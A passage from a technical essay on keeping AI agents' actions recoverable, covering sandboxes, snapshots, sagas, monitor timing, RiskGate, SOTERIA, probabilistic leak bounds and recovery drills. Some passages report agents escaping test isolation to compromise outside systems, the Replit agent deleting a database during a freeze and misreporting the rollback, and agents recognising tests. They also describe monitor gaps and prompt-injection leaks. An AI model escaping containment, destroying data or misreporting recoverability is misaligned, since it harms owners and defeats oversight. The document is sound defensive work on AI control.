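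For the forecasting work, the company could give the agent three machines of its own, a copy of the sales database without customers' names, a private branch of the code and $200 of prepaid computing. The machines have no internet access, and the staff put approved software packages on an internal server. The agent can't send email or write to the shared storage. If somebody stops the agent, the script deletes the three machines and the copies. This takes ten minutes whatever programs the agent has written, so nobody has to predict what those programs do.

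In the credits model, leaving out the message variable was sound if something outside the agent's control kept it at zero. Here, the lack of a network route keeps it at zero. Critics of world models described a choice between bounds too wide to be useful and bounds too narrow to be true. The company avoids that choice by giving the environment no network route, which makes a narrow bound true.

But the purchasing department can't use a forecast that never leaves the three machines, so some results have to get out. The agent will also sometimes need to change things that matter. Software engineers already have several techniques for keeping recovery possible in these cases.

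### Snapshots, versions, stages and compensation

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. It makes a state recoverable no matter how unusual the damage is, as long as the damage stays within the copied system. The copy must be intact, the fallback must have permission to write it back, and the restore must finish by the deadline. At 400 gigabytes an hour, the company can restore 1,600 gigabytes within its four-hour deadline.

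Somebody also has to notice the damage in time. Suppose the provider keeps the last seven nightly snapshots, and the agent corrupts the price list on the 1st of the month. By the morning of the 8th, every remaining snapshot contains the corrupted list, so the account has left the recoverable set even though the agent has done nothing for a week.

Versioned storage keeps the old version each time a file changes, so the fallback can restore the price list without touching anything else. The recoverable set then also includes states in which colleagues have kept working in other files, because their work is no longer erased by restoring a whole snapshot. This works only if the history identifies the agent's changes and the agent can't rewrite it.

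The history may also leave something out. Waghmare and Sufi found an example in Git, the version-control program. While a programmer is merging two lines of work, Git keeps markers showing that a merge is under way. If an agent saves a change at that point, the documented way of undoing it restores the files and the project history but not the markers. The programmer's next save would then be recorded as an ordinary change rather than a merge. This happened in both cases they tested, although another procedure might restore the markers.

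Staged release lets a change reach people gradually. The company might use the new forecasts for 5 of its 100 products for two weeks, then for 20, then for all of them. Until the first stage begins, the fallback can discard the new program. During that stage, it can return the five products to the old program, and few orders will have been placed on bad forecasts. This works only while the old program still runs and can read the current data. Each stage also has to last longer than faults take to appear, so a two-week stage would miss an error that shows up in the monthly stock count. Similarly, if every outgoing email waits in a queue for an hour, the half-price offer is recoverable during that hour.

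Some actions take effect outside the boundary at once, and the company can only compensate for them. A compensating transaction, such as cancelling a hotel room and paying the fee, leads to an acceptable state instead of the original one. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, a database technique from 1987 that divides a long job into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and gives each step Tᵢ a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If step j fails, the software runs the compensating transactions for the earlier steps in reverse order, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

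Compensation makes a state recoverable if every outstanding step can still be compensated, which depends on other people's terms and on having enough money. Suppose the agent has made three commitments that would cost $90, $150 and $200 to cancel. The fallback then needs $440 in reserve. If it has $500, the monitor must refuse a fourth commitment with a $100 cancellation fee. This is the same test as the certificate in the credits example, which required enough credits left to undo everything.

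### Two harmless steps that lose a file

Actions that can each be undone can together cause a permanent loss, so the company can't safely let the agent freely take every action that has an undo. Suppose the company has a price list and one backup. If the agent deletes the backup, the staff can copy the live file again. If it edits the live file, they can restore it from the backup. If it does both, no good copy remains.

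In each pair, the first number is the live file and the second is the backup, with 1 for a good copy and 0 for a lost one. The account starts at (1, 1). Deleting the backup leads to (1, 0) and editing the live file leads to (0, 1), and a single copy operation repairs either state. Doing both leads to (0, 0), which leaves nothing to copy. The list was wrong because its judgments hold only for actions taken from (1, 1).

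To find a condition that works for a sequence, suppose the agent takes actions a₁, …, aₙ and the fallback has an undo cᵢ for each. Undo cᵢ requires certain means Mᵢ, which might include a saved copy, a permission, a booking reference or another firm's agreement. The fallback runs cₙ first and c₁ last, and it succeeds if each undo's means are available when its turn comes. The company can ensure this by checking every new action aₖ against three rules:

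- The means Mₖ are in place beforehand, and the action itself doesn't remove them.
- The action removes nothing from M₁, …, Mₖ₋₁.
- The fallback has enough money and time for all k undos together.

The proof is by induction. Before the agent acts, there is nothing to undo. If the means of undoing the first k − 1 actions are intact before action k, they are still intact after it, and so are the means of undoing action k. Every action therefore leaves the means of undoing all earlier actions intact. An agent that edits the price list and then deletes the backup breaks the second rule. If it deletes the backup first, the later edit breaks the first rule, because the means of undoing that edit no longer exist.

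The undos and the disturbances must also leave these means intact. Suppose the agent keeps its booking references in the shared storage. If the fallback begins by restoring last night's snapshot, it erases today's references and can no longer cancel today's orders. The references belong in a log that neither the agent nor the restore can alter.

These rules are a little stricter than necessary. The agent could safely move the backup to another folder if the undo for that step moves it back before anything needs it. But undoing any earlier step would then depend on that undo working. Keeping the means of undoing in place throughout avoids this dependence, but also forbids some sequences that would have been recoverable.

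The resulting set differs from a list of actions that can be undone. Deleting a folder may have no undo of its own, but the company can allow it if a snapshot from a minute earlier covers the folder. The hundredth edit to a file may be unacceptable even though the first 99 were fine, because the storage for old versions is full.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to disclose data. Reading a customer's file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually doesn't either, but an agent that does both can send customer data to whoever runs the website in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore records each session and, once the agent has read data, treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

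They applied this rule to recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. In 29 of the runs where the attack succeeded, they could identify the action that served the attacker's goal. The session rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have paused 18. The session rule would have paused the other 11 only because it treats web visits as possible leaks.

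### A registry of 536 tools

To apply the sequence condition, a company has to know what each tool does and what would undo it. Waghmare and Sufi have drafted a registry of this information for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| No effect | 333 |
| Exactly restorable | 31 |
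| Compensable | 18 |
| Hard to recover, for example because it takes another person's help | 39 |
| Irreversible | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are classed as having no undo. These labels are draft judgments made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, 67 were more severe than the registry's, and six were less severe. The review was not independent, because an AI proposed most of the ratings and the reviewer approved them in batches. The sample also deliberately included many tools from the rarer classes, so the result doesn't mean that half the registry is wrong.

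Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Those facts depend on where a company uses the tool. The correct label can vary even for closing a browser tab. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The registry is therefore most useful as a cautious starting point. Under their rules, a company can reclassify an edit to a private file as restorable, but only if the software confirms before each call that it has saved the earlier version. A disclosure keeps its class even if there is a saved copy.

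Also, 115 out of 536 is not the chance that an agent's next action is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes a similar mistake in one result. It defines a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo, and concludes that n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n with unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. If two of ten tools send email or make payments, the formula predicts at least 20 such actions in every 100, but an agent might read 98 files and send two emails.

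Counting calls instead of tools avoids this error. Suppose 1% of an agent's calls appear irreversible and it makes 400 calls a day. The company can expect about four such calls daily, few enough for somebody to check each one beforehand. The rate is useful for planning these checks, but it is a poor measure of danger. If the agent reads twice as many files, the rate falls to about 0.5%, although the agent still makes the same four calls. A thank-you note and a binding contract also count equally toward the rate. Anyone who classifies calls one at a time would probably count deleting a spare backup as reversible, so a low rate doesn't show that an agent's whole sequence of actions is recoverable.

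### Finding the way back before, during and after

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for an undo and runs it before the agent acts. For each kind of work, a person writes down which tool reverses which, under what conditions and how completely. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches these rules for a sequence of undos and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact undo can score 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and the software blocks the change if that score is below 0.80.

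Kang and colleagues tested this with six language models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. One of the stronger models' scores fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. The software most often blocked calls there to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers may have been entitled to request.

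The gains may have little to do with the search for undos. In another test on the airline tasks, the researchers kept only the rules for unconditional exact undos. The airline had no such undos, so the software blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from changing bookings.

The software never carried out the undos it found, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked. Scoring by the weakest step also doesn't account for shared reserves, so two undos can each score 1 even if the company has enough money for only one of them.

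Chang and Geng's design preserves the means of recovery while the work goes on. The software records each step's inputs and results, its compensating action, and whatever that action will need, such as a booking number and a cancellation deadline. It also records which steps depend on which, so if a flight falls through, it can find and cancel the hotel room and train tickets that depended on that flight. This record supplies much of what the sequence condition requires, provided the software also refuses later steps that would use up what an earlier step needs for recovery.

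Chang and Geng tested language models on four planning puzzles in March 2025. In one, friends needed lifts to a wedding when an accident at 1 p.m. slowed traffic near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although the original schedule had him arriving there at 12:40. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but an agent that plans its own recovery from memory can still misremember what it has already done, which is a good reason to keep the log outside the model. The puzzles involved no real bookings or cancellations, and Chang and Geng give no success rates for their system, so the evidence supports the log more than it supports the compensation.

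Zhai and colleagues consider recovery after a user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their software finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly undone. It keeps the work before that action, undoes what follows where necessary, and lets the agent make a new plan. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with simulated tools. Each change of instructions conflicted with something the agent had already done, which it could compensate for but not exactly undo.

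This method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent undid everything and started again. Result quality was similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. An agent that knew the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the late change.

The published procedure undoes actions in the order the agent took them, which can fail when one action depends on another. Suppose the agent opened an account with a supplier and then placed an order through it. Closing the account first would leave the company unable to cancel the order. A saga avoids this by undoing the most recent action first. The experiment would rarely have revealed the problem, because the software undid fewer than one action per run on average.

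Zhai and colleagues also argue that once an agent has taken an action that it can only compensate for, better planning cannot remove the loss. They advise changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or reordering the work so that irreversible steps come last. An agent that finishes and checks the whole analysis before it pays for anything will find most mistakes while they are still free to correct.

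### Disclosure, payments and reliance

Effects that cross the boundary need separate treatment because the fallback cannot reverse them. For example, it cannot undo the disclosure of customer records once somebody has read them, so the company must either keep the agent from sending the records or ensure that it never has them. This is why the agent's copy of the sales database has no names in it.

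Payments cross the boundary too, but the company can limit them. If the agent has a prepaid card with $200 on it, the staff can count a state as recovered even if the $200 is gone. The card doesn't limit obligations, though. A $10 first payment might commit the company to a five-year contract. The company could restrict the card to suppliers whose terms somebody has read, but then the agent couldn't buy from most of the market.

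Other people's reliance is harder to control because the agent doesn't create it alone. Suppose the agent publishes a cleaned table of past sales inside the company on Monday. Nobody uses it yet, so the fallback can delete it. By Friday, six colleagues have written reports that read from the table, and deleting it would break those reports. The change has become harder to reverse even though the agent has done nothing since Monday.

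The company can slow this down by giving the table an expiry date and letting only two people use it at first. Once others depend on it, a better fallback would stop the agent and keep the table available. The target set C would then include a working copy of the table and a named person to maintain it.

### Agents that left their test environments

All of these arrangements assume that the boundary holds. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes in general terms a 2026 case at the company in which a boundary failed. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

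Such an escape affects a recovery claim in the same way as leaving the half-price offer out of the model. Deleting the test machines would restore everything inside the boundary but would not repair the damage at another company. A boundary that contained last year's agent may also fail to contain a more capable one, so the company can assume isolation only for a particular agent and has to test it again when the agent changes.

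*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the first changes OpenAI made. OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that models write and designed the network controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent access rights, and began using its own models to attack the boundaries continuously.

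Removing shared services makes the barriers more independent. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, it has a 0.01% chance of getting through both. If a fault in a shared service opens both barriers, the chance may be close to 1%.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use, and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. These measures make an escape less likely and shorter, but they can't undo what an agent does outside.

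### What the boundary costs

OpenAI's tighter boundary delayed its research. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller jobs that didn't yet meet the new standard. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

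Requests for approval also interrupt harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed their session rule on 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, and only 119 would have finished without a pause for approval. Saving earlier versions of files removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests across all 1,209 harmless runs, because hardly any of the requests concerned edits to private files.

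The forecasting company would lose little by keeping programming and experiments inside the boundary, since the agent can do most of that work on copies. Restricting purchasing the same way would cost more. Suppose a month of computing costs $700 if the order is final and $900 if the company can cancel for a full refund. Insisting on reversible orders adds $200 to the price of each one. If the company would cancel only one order in ten, final orders would waste an average of $70 each, so it would do better to accept them and count an occasional $700 loss as an acceptable difference in its definition of recovery. This reasoning doesn't apply to the customer records, because the company has already decided that losing them is a failure.

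## Checking membership during work and testing the claim

Whatever losses the company accepts, its monitor must repeatedly check whether the agent may continue. As with Simplex, the state can change between a check and a takeover, so every state the account could reach before the fallback takes control must be in the recoverable set.

### Seventy actions after the decision to stop

Suppose the monitor reads the state every h seconds and needs d seconds to turn a reading into a decision to intervene. The fallback then needs another s seconds to gain control. If the check at time t passes, the next reading comes at t + h, and a takeover based on that reading happens at t + h + d + s. The check at t therefore has to cover a period of

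Δ = h + d + s.

Let Reach(x, Δ) be all the states the account could pass through in that period, starting from x, whatever the agent and everyone else do. The agent may continue only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R(b).

The delay s can be long compared with how fast an agent acts. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, can take up to 35 seconds to halt a model's output. If an agent takes two actions a second (an assumed rate), it can take 70 more actions after somebody has decided to stop it. With a check every 5 seconds and 10 seconds to reach a decision, Δ is 50 seconds, and the margin has to cover 100 actions.

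Nobody can list the states that 100 actions might lead to. With ten kinds of action available at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A certificate like the one in the credits example avoids the list. There, B was the number of credits left minus the cost of undoing every change, and the states with B ≥ 0 were recoverable. If nothing can lower B by more than r per second, it is enough to check that

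B(x) ≥ rΔ.

Mehmood and colleagues shrink the recoverable set in the same way, but with a single control period in place of Δ.

The company can do the same with money. Canceling the agent's three commitments would cost $440, and the account holds $500. If each action can spend up to $1 from that balance, 100 actions before the fallback takes over could reduce it to $400, which wouldn't cover the cancellations. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the fallback when the balance falls to $540, and the account is already below that.

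According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor stops a job by sending its identifier to Control Room. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. Refusing further output doesn't by itself end a program that the model has already started, so a company with a similar system would also have to count the time its script needs to shut down the agent's machines.

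Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or if somebody tampers with it, so an agent can't gain freedom by disabling it. But a fault in the control system can stop the agent at any moment, including halfway through a database rewrite, so the fallback must also be able to recover from unplanned stops.

A margin works only for quantities that change at a limited rate. The agent can delete the last backup in one action, however much money is left. The monitor has to check actions like this before they run, while the agent waits. The agent could read files and run experiments at full speed but wait for approval before any action that affects backups, permissions or contracts. The company can also slow the agent down. At one action every ten seconds, the agent can take at most four actions in 35 seconds.

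### A viability index that can look healthy too long

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) apply viability theory directly to AI agents. Their Agent Viability Framework requires a system to monitor an agent continuously, predict when it will reach a limit, and respond only by restricting it further. Their program, RiskGate, implements the framework.

RiskGate summarises the agent's condition in a viability index:

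VI = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin.

Each margin is at most 1, reaches 0 at its limit and is negative beyond it. The drift margin falls as the agent's recent results and choice of tools move away from a reference pattern. The fairness margin falls as RiskGate blocks requests from some groups of customers more often than from others. The stability margin falls when the algorithm that adjusts RiskGate's thresholds becomes erratic. To estimate the time left, RiskGate fits a straight line through the last 50 values of the index and extends it to zero. If the slope is b, the predicted time left is t* = −VI/b.

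None of the margins describes the account itself. An agent could delete the only backup with a tool it uses every day, and the drift margin would hardly change.

The prediction is also for the index as a whole, so a single margin can reach zero much sooner, as one of the paper's worked examples shows. An agent handles 500 loan applications, and the block rate for a minority group rises steadily above everyone else's. After 300 applications, the fairness margin is down to 0.376, but the other two are high, so the index is 0.760. The index is falling so slowly that RiskGate predicts it will take another 1,219 applications to reach zero, while the fairness margin will take only about 181. After 500 applications, the fairness margin is below its limit, at −0.04, while the index is still 0.634.

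Marín and Chaudhary call the prediction conservative because the index can't reach zero until at least one margin has. But this means the prediction tends to overestimate the time left, so a warning based on it may come too late. They acknowledge that the average hides a single failing margin, and suggest a separate prediction for each margin. RiskGate also classifies the agent's condition by its worst margin. In the example, it intervenes after 300 applications because of a separate target for the gap between groups.

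The tighten-only rule has a better justification, which is that raising a limit can hide drift. The drift margin is (τ − D)/τ, where D is the measured drift and τ is the limit. With D at 0.08 and τ at 0.085, the margin is about 0.06, so the agent is close to its limit. If an attacker can get RiskGate to raise τ to 0.16, the margin rises to 0.5 even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. RiskGate's automatic controller may therefore lower its limits or stop the agent, but never raise a limit. If the controller becomes too strict, a person has to relax it, or a separate learning algorithm may do so slowly as evidence accumulates.

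For recovery, tighter isn't always safer, because a newly tightened limit can interrupt a half-finished database rewrite.

Marín and Chaudhary also prove that the viability kernel under this rule is never empty. The controller may always stop the agent, and they count every state in which it has done so as acceptable. So from any acceptable state, the controller can keep its limits unchanged until the system reaches one, then stop the agent, which leads to an acceptable state by definition. If "controller switched off" counted as an acceptable state, the same argument would put the car in its viability kernel at 20 m/s and one metre from the wall.

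They describe the theorem as deliberately weak, and they don't model what happens after the stop. The company most needs to know what happens then, because the outside labelling service keeps charging after the script has stopped the agent. To show that the agent could stay within its limits without a stop, they would need to show that tightening outpaces drift, but they only assume this.

They also leave quantitative evaluation to later work. They compare RiskGate's design with eleven failures that other researchers documented in live agents, and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. This comparison doesn't include rates of missed warnings or false alarms.

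### Monitors that enforce written rules

In the paper's other worked example, an attacker makes transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. The index hardly moves from 0.913. RiskGate blocks the fifth transfer because it matches a written rule against splitting payments, but the first four, totaling $19,200, have already gone through.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole system on written rules. A language model drafts them from a company's policy documents, and people check and complete them. One airline rule lets an agent cancel a reservation only if an earlier call has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. Before acting, the agent writes a plan, and a theorem prover checks that every path through it obeys the rules, satisfies each tool's requirements and can't get stuck. If the checks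 keep failing, the agent works from a partly verified plan. A monitor then checks each proposed call against the rules and everything the agent has done so far. If it blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way to finish.

Checking the plan makes it possible to enforce duties that come later. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks only past actions would allow the write and couldn't make the agent read the file afterwards. The company could use the same method to reject any plan that makes a booking without recording the reference number and cancellation deadline.

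He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks and found no rule violations. None of the alternatives avoided violations on more than 93% of tasks. Soteria also helped agents finish their work. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents using Soteria completed 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. On harder tasks with files, documents and terminals, the figures were 18.6% and 11.6%.

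The success rates are more informative than the absence of violations, because the monitor blocks any action that would break the rules, and He and colleagues counted violations of those same rules. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. When they removed the monitor but kept the checked plans, one model committed 12 violations on the airline tasks and another model committed 22. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and a set of rules that didn't cover binding offers would allow the half-price email.

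Some rules depend on facts that a monitor can only estimate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to a supplier. A classifier puts the chance of sensitive data at 90% for A and 20% for B, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 27.2%. But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains. The highest possible chance of a leak under any correlation is 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks at 30% would therefore stop the file only if it used the worst-case figure.

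The independence assumption can be much more misleading when an agent repeats a step. If the redaction tool fails 10% of the time and misses the same names on a second run, the failure rate after both runs is still 10%, whereas assuming independence would give 1%.

The exact worst case takes too long to compute for complicated runs, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that never underestimates it. On recorded sequences of shell commands, the approximation blocked every sequence whose true worst case exceeded the 50% limit and no others. A method that assumed independence blocked only 70% of the sequences over the limit. The approximation took about a fifth of a second on average. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out the more complicated sequences, so these results show that the approximation is accurate in simple cases but don't measure how often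 files leak.

The method has a serious weakness for open-ended work, because the bound can reach 100% over a long run even when each risk is small. If the agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of containing sensitive data, the risks could be correlated so that exactly one file always contains some. In that worst case, sending the result would certainly leak data, so the monitor would block every attempt to send it. The company would have to start again from files it knows to be clean, or find evidence that rules out the worst correlations.

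### Who decides whether the account is recoverable

A monitor needs to know whether the backups work, and the agent's answer may be wrong. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. By his account, the agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

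The agent had classified a recoverable state as unrecoverable. Anyone who believed the agent might have abandoned the data or spent weeks rebuilding it. The opposite mistake would be worse for a monitor, because an agent that wrongly reports a good backup could get permission to delete the only copy. An agent can make either mistake without intending to deceive, since a language model can make confident claims about a backup without checking the storage system.

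The monitor should instead get its information from the systems that would carry out the recovery. It can query the storage service for which snapshots exist and when they expire, and regularly restore one table to a spare machine. The agent's warnings are still useful. If it reports that a step can't be undone, the monitor can pause the step and check. But the monitor should never rely on the agent's assurance to allow an action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't bypass their monitor or change its policy, and the company needs to make sure the agent can't do either to its own monitor.

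### Starting the fallback without warning

Restoring one table shows that one part of the fallback works. To test the whole recovery, the company has to carry it out in the following steps.

1. **Choose states near the boundary.** In the credits example, these are the states with just enough credits to undo everything, such as 3 credits and two changes. In the account, the cash reserve might barely cover the cancellation fees, or the last good snapshot might be about to expire. Staff can create such states in a copy of the account.
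2. **Start the fallback unannounced.** Neither the agent nor the engineer on duty should know that a drill is coming. Some drills should take place at night and at weekends, and some should interrupt the agent at the worst moment, such as halfway through a rewrite.
3. **Measure time, residue and loss.** The clock starts when the monitor should have intervened and stops when the account reaches the target set C. Residue is whatever still differs from the intended result, such as a leftover login or scheduled job. Loss includes money spent and colleagues' work erased.
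4. **Let somebody else judge the result.** The person who checks the account against C shouldn't be the one who ran the recovery. The company's definition requires thirty days of forecasts without attention, so a drill hasn't passed until those days are over or somebody has replayed them in the copy.
5. **Repeat the drills after every change** to the agent's model, tools or permissions, or to the fallback.

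A written list of test scenarios can't replace running them, because the tests may catch fewer faults than their descriptions suggest. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) planted 25 faults in agents for regulated industries such as banking and healthcare, and generated tests in four ways. Based on the test descriptions, they expected to find between 55% and 64% of the faults, depending on the method, but running the tests revealed between 40% and 57%. The size of this gap is uncertain, because for the researchers' own method it nearly disappeared or reversed with two other language models.

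### What 300 successful drills establish

If the fallback fails with probability p each time, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 drills without a failure, p is 0.99%. This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend for estimating how often a tool fails. One failure in 300 drills would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

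A bound of 1% applies to each takeover. If the monitor hands over ten times a year and the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of at least one failed recovery in the year is nearly 10%. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 successful drills.

At up to four hours each, 300 runs of the script could take 1,200 hours, or five days on ten copies of the account running around the clock. But the company can't surprise the same engineers 300 times. If it manages 12 unannounced drills with people and all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%. It should report the two results separately, because 300 successful runs of the script provide no evidence that anyone will answer the alert on a Saturday.

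The drills also have to be independent. If all 300 restore the same snapshot, they amount to about one test of the snapshot system, because a fault in that snapshot would affect every drill.

Conformal methods make better use of the measurements than counting passes and failures does. They use past results to set a limit that the next result is unlikely to exceed, without assuming that the results follow a particular distribution. Suppose the company has timed 99 drills, all of which met the deadline, and the fifth-longest took 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the next drill is exchangeable with these, meaning that all 100 results could equally well have come in any order, its time is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it takes longer than 3 hours and 20 minutes is therefore at most 5%.

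The company can set a monitor's alarm the same way. It collects 99 states from which the fallback failed in test copies, has the monitor score the danger of each, and sets the alarm to sound at or above the fifth-lowest score. A new unrecoverable state from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring too low to trigger the alarm. This could correct a learned monitor that overestimates its fallback. But the 5% is an average over all such states, so the monitor could still miss every state of one uncommon kind.

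**Rare states** weaken both methods. Suppose the fallback always fails from one kind of state, and one in a thousand of the states the agent visits is of that kind. There is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen drills will all miss it. If each of the agent's 400 daily calls leads to a new state, the account will enter such a state about every two and a half days. Sampling near the boundary helps if the company knows where the boundary is, but nobody would have chosen to test a state with an outstanding half-price offer before noticing that such offers were possible.

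**Drift** makes old results unreliable even if nobody changes the agent. The company can restore 1,600 gigabytes within its deadline, or 1,200 if it must also allow for an hour's outage at the provider. If the account holds 1,150 gigabytes and grows by 100 a month, every drill may succeed today, but the same recovery could miss the deadline next month if that outage occurs. The claim should therefore expire when storage reaches 1,200 gigabytes, whatever the date.

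**Agents that recognise tests** may bring the account into different states in drills than in real work. Language models sometimes write that they might be in a test. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the models behave differently when they suspect a test.

This problem affects recovery drills less than it affects tests of the agent's conduct. The company is testing the fallback, so staff can damage a copy of the account themselves, as badly as the agent's permissions would allow. They can also start some drills during real work, so that the agent can't recognise a test before it loses control. But drills in test copies won't include a hidden scheduled job if the agent creates one only when it believes the work is real and staff never think to add one themselves.

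### A claim that somebody can check

Tuan and Sanyal propose a signed certificate for each agent that records what the agent may do, the tests, the results, the verdict and the date. The certificate expires after a set time and covers only one combination of code, model and rules. That combination needs to include configuration too. An agent they ran alongside the normal process at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

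The certificate requires an agent to pass only 95% of its tests, which is too lenient for recovery. A fallback could fail 15 of 300 drills and still qualify, although its true failure rate might be over 7%. An average also doesn't show which drills failed, and losing the customer records once is worse than missing the deadline by a minute 15 times.

For the forecasting account, a claim that an outsider could check might read as follows, assuming the company has carried out the drills.

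| Part of the claim | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Failure set | An outsider has customer records, no good copy of the records remains, or recovery costs more than $500. |
| Fallback | The engineer on duty runs a named version of the script, using credentials and backups that the agent can't reach. |
| Boundary | The claim covers the company's cloud account. The agent can affect the outside world only through forecasts sent to the purchasing department and a $200 prepaid card for approved suppliers. |
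| Disturbances | Colleagues may do anything their permissions allow, which doesn't include deleting snapshots. The provider may have one outage of up to an hour. The claim excludes intruders with administrator rights. |
| Deadline | The account reaches the written target set within four hours of takeover. The monitor allows for 50 seconds of further actions before takeover. |
| Evidence | The script succeeded in 300 drills and the staff in 12 unannounced ones. The company publishes the kinds of state it sampled, the times, the residue and the losses. |
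| Expiry | The claim lapses after 90 days, when storage reaches 1,200 gigabytes, or when anyone changes the model, tools, permissions, configuration or script. |

The company should also publish the rule its monitor uses to classify a state as recoverable. If a drill starts from a state that passes this rule, stays within the listed disturbances and still misses the deadline, the claim is false, no matter how many other drills have succeeded. The company then has to improve the fallback or exclude that kind of state, and restart the drill count.
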